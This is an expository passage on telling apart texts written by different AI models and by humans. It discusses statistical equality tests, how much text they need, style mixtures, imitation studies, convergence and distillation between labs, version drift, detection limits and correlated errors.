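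A model can inherit another model's style. Ko and colleagues applied ATLAS to six public models that had learned from the outputs of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to the right teacher. They also tested models with no reported teacher, and ATLAS matched 85.2% of the texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 to Claude and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. This does not prove that either model learned from those families, because similar training data could also produce similar styles. But a tester who finds that a text resembles Claude's has to consider that Kimi may have written it.

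### What the accuracies imply for an equality test

An equality test needs more text than a classifier because it doesn't use training texts, and the gap is largest for closely related models. In the running example, a tester who knows both models' word frequencies identifies the source of a 300-word text 96% of the time. The classifier's accuracy for the two Llama 3.1 models was 59%. To lower the tester's accuracy to that level, the difference in each word's frequency would have to shrink from 10% to about 1.3%. DELVE would then need about a million words from each model for 80% power, instead of 17,600. This is a rough upper estimate. The true differences are probably larger, because the classifier had limited training data, and in real vocabularies some words are much more common than others.

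A classifier that is often wrong about single texts can still reliably identify which model wrote a batch. For example, if a classifier is right 59% of the time and labels 100 texts, all written by the same one of the two Llama models, the majority label is right about 97% of the time. This assumes that its errors are independent and equally likely for both models.

A classifier can also serve as an equality test. The tester trains it on half of the texts in each of two equal groups, then applies it to the other halves. If both groups have the same source and came from comparable prompts, it should do no better than guessing. If its accuracy is 59%, the test needs about 190 held-out texts in total for 80% power at the 5% level. At 97%, five are usually enough, since the chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32. Training the classifier is difficult when the questioned group is small.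 With only 10 training texts, the classifier of Sun and colleagues was right 40.3% of the time on the four smaller chat models, compared with 96.3% after training on 10,000 texts from each model.

The accuracies also apply only when the text comes from one of the models in the training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. With enough text, an equality test could have rejected ChatGPT as the source.

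## What happens as AI writing becomes more varied

The calculations so far assume that each model has a single set of word frequencies, but real models are less uniform. One model can write in many styles, in which case a test may reject the true source. Different models can come to write alike, in which case the test fails to reject wrong candidates. A model's habits can also change when its developer releases a new version, which makes the reference corpus out of date and can lead to either error.

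### One model with many styles

A model's output is a style mixture, a blend of several styles that each have their own word frequencies, in proportions that depend on what users ask for. Suppose a tester compares models A and B from the running example, but only 30% of A's text has A's usual word frequencies. The other 70%, which A wrote to users' instructions, happens to match B's word frequencies. The difference in each word's frequency then shrinks to 30% of its original size. DELVE depends on the square of that difference, so the squared distance falls to 9% of its original value, and the test needs about 11 times as much text.

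| Share of A's text with its usual frequencies | Squared distance that remains | Words per side for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 17,600 |
| 70% | 49% | 36,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 70,000 |
| 30% | 9% | 195,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,760,000 |

Detection also depends on whether the styles mix within each text or only across texts. If every 1,000-word text blends 30% of A's usual style with 70% of B's, A's favored words occur about 480 times per text, compared with 450 for B. A tester who knows which words A favors would then pick the wrong model about 17% of the time, up from less than 0.1%. But if 30 of 100 texts are entirely in A's usual style, those 30 are as easy to recognize as before. DELVE averages all 100 texts, and with 100,000 reference words it detects the difference only 36% of the time. Counting A's favored words in each text would reveal about 30 texts with more than 500 of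 them, whereas B would produce almost none.

A mixture can also make the test reject a true match. Suppose one model has two styles, with the word frequencies of A and B. The reference corpus contains equal amounts of each, but the questioned texts are 80% in one style and 20% in the other. The two averages differ by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 times the difference between the styles, so their squared distance is again 9% of that between A and B, or 0.00000036. With 100,000 words per side, the expected z-score is 1.3, and a 5% test rejects the true source 36% of the time. With a million words per side, the expected z-score is 13, and the test almost always rejects it. More text makes this error more likely, as it does when the topics of two batches differ.

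Two styles from the same model can easily differ more than two models do. If the styles were as far apart as the two topics in the earlier example, the expected z-score would already be about 3.1 at 10,000 words per side, and the test would reject the true source more than 90% of the time.

A tester who knows a model's styles can sample each one separately and compare the questioned texts with the blend that fits them best. In the example, an 80–20 blend fits exactly, so the true source passes. But each added style also makes a candidate harder to rule out. If a model can write like both A and B in any proportion, it fits texts by either one, and word counts can't exclude it however much text is tested.

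### How far a model can change its style

Studies of imitation give some idea of how much a model can vary its style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples by an ordinary person and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked them to write that text in the person's style. They did this for about 400 people. To judge the imitations, they trained attribution models on the people's real writing and counted how often these models ranked the right person among the five most likely authors. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

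| Kind of text | Person's real texts | Imitation with five samples | Summary only, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |
| Forum posts | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |

The high figures for news are weak evidence about style, because journalists cover different subjects and the summary alone was nearly enough to identify them. The samples helped with emails, blogs and forum posts, but the imitations were still much less recognizable than the real texts. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made very little difference.

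In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. Six methods that judge whether two texts share an author mostly rejected the imitations, and more elaborate instructions gave no consistent improvement. Two of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Part of the reason is that people tend to repeat their favorite words and GPT-4o did not repeat them enough, so in all three collections the imitations had more distinct words for their length than the target's own writing.

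GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, got similar results with six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles, which probably made the task easier, since consistency was the best predictor of success. They measured the distance between an imitation and the real reviews with a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together. Most models' imitations were too far from the real reviews to pass as the same author's work. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied far more sentences and phrases from the samples than people reuse from their own reviews. Most models' texts also stayed largely separate from the human ones, which suggests that the models kept some of their own style while imitating someone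 else.

Newer models can imitate some people without any samples of their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the usernames of 565 Reddit users and the forums where they posted, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the intended user from at least one comment for 88 users (16%). It did so for 45% of the 166 users whom it had rated as familiar and also recognized from their real comments. This is weak evidence about word frequencies, because one model both wrote and judged the comments, and the subject matter may have revealed the user.

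These studies used different models, authors and measures, so they cannot show whether the range of styles is growing. They do suggest that asking a model to imitate another person's style changes only part of its writing. None of them estimated the size of that part, which a tester would need for the dilution table.

### Different models that write alike

When models' word frequencies converge, the true source still passes the test, but so do the others. If the 10% differences in the running example shrink to 5%, a tester with 33 wrong candidates needs about 100,000 words from each source, instead of 25,000, to expect fewer than one wrong candidate to pass.

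Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found AI writing to be homogeneous, including one in which stories by different models followed similar narratives. They also cite *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, in which Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that recent models from several companies share a dense style that saves tokens but is harder for people to read. That study covers only some common models, writing in English, on a limited number of chat topics and coding projects.

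Desai and colleagues tested whether such similarities make models impossible to tell apart. They collected 2,542 texts by 34 models that 11 AI labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. Every model received the same 75 prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Typical lengths ranged from about 900 words for news to 2,000 for stories. The researchers then asked five recent models to identify the lab, model family and exact model behind each text, without web access, reference texts or a list of candidates. The table shows how often each of the five named the right lab.

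| Model that judged the texts | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight labs | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

The three largest labs still have recognizable styles. Opus 5.5 was about as accurate on their opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese. The judges gave similar descriptions of each lab's style: GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude's writing is dryly witty and ends quietly, and Gemini uses many adjectives and invents sources for its news articles. Many of these traits are not differences in word frequency, so a word-count test would probably need more than one text to match these results.

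The judges scored high on the three labs partly because they named those labs often. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, because it also assigned many texts from smaller labs to these two. These percentages depend on the collection, in which 21 of the 34 models came from the smaller labs. If Claude had instead written 30% of the texts, the smaller labs 10%, and OpenAI and Google the rest, about 94% of the answers naming Anthropic would have been right with the same error rates.

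The three best judges wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and by GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's two newest models to GPT. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A US government advisory reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. But the errors don't always fit the reports of distillation. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used Claude's outputs for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 correctly assigned 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba.

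The judges may also guess a well-known model when they don't recognize a style. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where the judges attributed a smaller lab's text to Claude, because the judges cited few of Claude's distinctive traits in those texts. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions.

### A check with word frequencies

To find out whether the judges' errors reflected real similarities, Desai and colleagues used Burrows's Delta to compare the models. They measured the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as sentence length and the use of dashes. For each kind of text, they averaged each model's scores and calculated the distance between every pair of models on the prompts both answered.

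In all three kinds of text, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab. Among the other labs' models, the more closely a model's word frequencies matched Claude's rather than GPT's, the more often the judges assigned its texts to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while earlier models from these labs were at least 0.27 away.

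Two random halves of one model's own texts were about 0.2 apart, which is close to the distance between Kimi K3 and Claude. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the halves contain fewer texts and those texts respond to different prompts, both of which raise the distance. Given enough text, an equality test on matched prompts might still separate Kimi K3 from Claude.

Desai and colleagues also checked whether the dense style described by Clark and colleagues could explain the similarity. They measured density in six ways, including how often a text stacks three or more nouns in a row, and removed the variation in word frequencies and other features that these measures predicted, averaging 6% to 8%. Afterward, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model. The shifts toward Claude kept a median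 of 60% of their size, and those toward GPT kept all of it. Much of the convergence is therefore toward a particular lab's style, and only some of it is toward a style that all recent models share.

A match with Claude or GPT is a match with a group of models, so the tester needs reference text from each model in the group to narrow it down.

### Changes from one version to the next

Suppose a new version of model A has moved 30% of the way from A's old word frequencies toward B's. Its squared distance from the old reference corpus is 9% of the squared distance between A and B, and its squared distance from B is 49%. With a million words per side, a test for equal word frequencies rejects both candidates, though A is still closer. Once the new version has moved more than halfway, picking the nearest candidate gives B.

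The writing of models from two of the smaller labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, seems to have changed enough between releases to affect attribution. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) to Moonshot, 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 (April), and none of those by Kimi K3 (July). The judges mostly took MiniMax's February model for Claude and its June model for GPT. In news and opinion pieces, Delta also placed the February model closest to a Claude model and the June model closest to a GPT model.

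Writing from the three largest labs' models has been steadier. Opus 5.5 identified the lab behind 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it. Exact versions were harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right version for 64% of the texts by three older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, whose writing style it had little or no chance to learn. A tester who can sample the current models avoids this problem, but two versions may still differ too little to tell apart.

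New versions also affect tests that only distinguish AI writing from human writing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained detectors on scientific abstracts by one AI model and tested them on abstracts by others. A detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the abstracts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while detectors tested on the same model they were trained on nearly always caught at least 89%. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the commercial detector Pangram labeled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. The company reported detecting 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that their shorter texts or different prompts may explain the gap. Pangram's performance improved greatly after an update in May.

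Human writing also changes over time, which can lead to false accusations. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later ones, all from before ChatGPT. It recognized 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Given the same 2010 reference, the mixture method of Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero. Testers who still use human text from before 2022 as their reference have the same problem, and they cannot easily replace that text because nobody can be sure that newer text is free of AI.

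Ren and colleagues reduced the problem by also learning from the unlabeled texts being tested. Their method takes known AI abstracts and a mixed batch from the same year, then finds the texts in the batch that resemble the known ones. Its recognition of human sentences barely changed, from 90.2% in 2010 to 89.8% in 2020, although it was weaker at detecting AI text. Because the method relies on AI texts resembling one another, convergence between models makes AI text easier to separate from human text. Convergence also makes individual models harder to identify.

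### The limit on judging one text

If AI writing came to match human writing, no detector could work. Ren and colleagues express this as a limit that depends on the total variation distance, d, between human and AI texts. Suppose a detector labels every text in some set S as AI, and people and machines write equally many texts. If A(S) is the probability that an AI text falls in the set, and H(S) the probability that a human text does, the detector's accuracy is

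$$\tfrac12\big[A(S)+1-H(S)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1+A(S)-H(S)\big]\le\frac{1+d}{2}.$$

The inequality holds because d is the largest value of A(S) − H(S) over all sets S. The best possible accuracy is 50% when d is 0, the same as guessing, and 55% when d is 0.1.

Current texts are far from this limit. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of entirely machine-written benchmark documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. That is an average accuracy of 98.5%, so d must be at least 0.97 for documents of this kind, which averaged about 750 words. Ren and colleagues separated human and AI abstracts almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, when the training and test texts came from the same sources.

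The limit also applies only to the amount of text that the detector judges at once. In the running example, d is 0.1 for a single word, but it grows with each additional word if the words are independent. The table shows the best possible accuracy for a tester who knows both models' word frequencies.

| Words in the text | Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% |
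| 100 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 96% |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 99.9% |

The same argument works for whole texts, as in the earlier majority vote on 100 texts. Under the same assumptions, a detector that is right only 55% of the time on single texts is right 99.9% of the time on 1,000 texts from one source. This is the main reply to the claim that detection must fail as AI writing becomes more human. For any two sources P and Q, the distance between n independent draws from each satisfies

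$$d_n\ge1-\Big(\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}\Big)^n.$$

The sum measures how much the sources overlap, and it equals 1 only if they are identical. If it is any smaller, its nth power shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the distance approaches 1. The overlap in the running example is 0.995, and for 1,000 words its nth power is 0.007. If the models differed by 1% instead of 10%, the overlap would be 0.99995, and reaching 0.007 would take 100,000 words.

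Besides independence, this reply assumes that the tester knows, or can learn, how the two sources differ.

### Whether the evidence is independent

Words within a text are not independent, because they cluster. Whole texts are closer to independent, but they may share a prompt, a topic or a hidden instruction. Suppose the correlation between a detector's errors on any two texts in a batch is ρ. Then n texts carry only as much evidence as

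$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 100 texts are worth about 9, and no number of texts is worth more than 10. For the two Llama 3.1 models, a majority vote on 100 texts would then be right only about 71% of the time, not 97%.

The results of Desai and colleagues show that errors depend much more on which model wrote the text when the source is unfamiliar. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 35% of the texts from the eight smaller labs. If its errors had been independent of the source, it would have been right on about 26 of Kimi K3's 75 texts, but it was right on none. Giving the same judge more texts by Kimi K3 would only make a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

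Repeating the judgment does not help much either. In another part of the study, Fable 5.2 tried five times to name the person behind each of 1,240 Reddit comments and was right in about 30% of attempts. It was right all five times for 25% of the comments and wrong all five times for 63%. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been below 1% and about 16%. Success depended mostly on whether the model was already familiar with the writer.

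A tester can measure the dependence between texts by using texts from a known source. The tester scores batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 texts, written for prompts as varied as those behind the questioned texts, and records the standard deviation of the batch averages at each size. If the texts are independent, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 each time the batch size grows tenfold. If it stops shrinking, the remaining variation comes from something the texts in a batch share, such as a prompt or a style, and larger batches will reduce it only if their texts vary in that respect.
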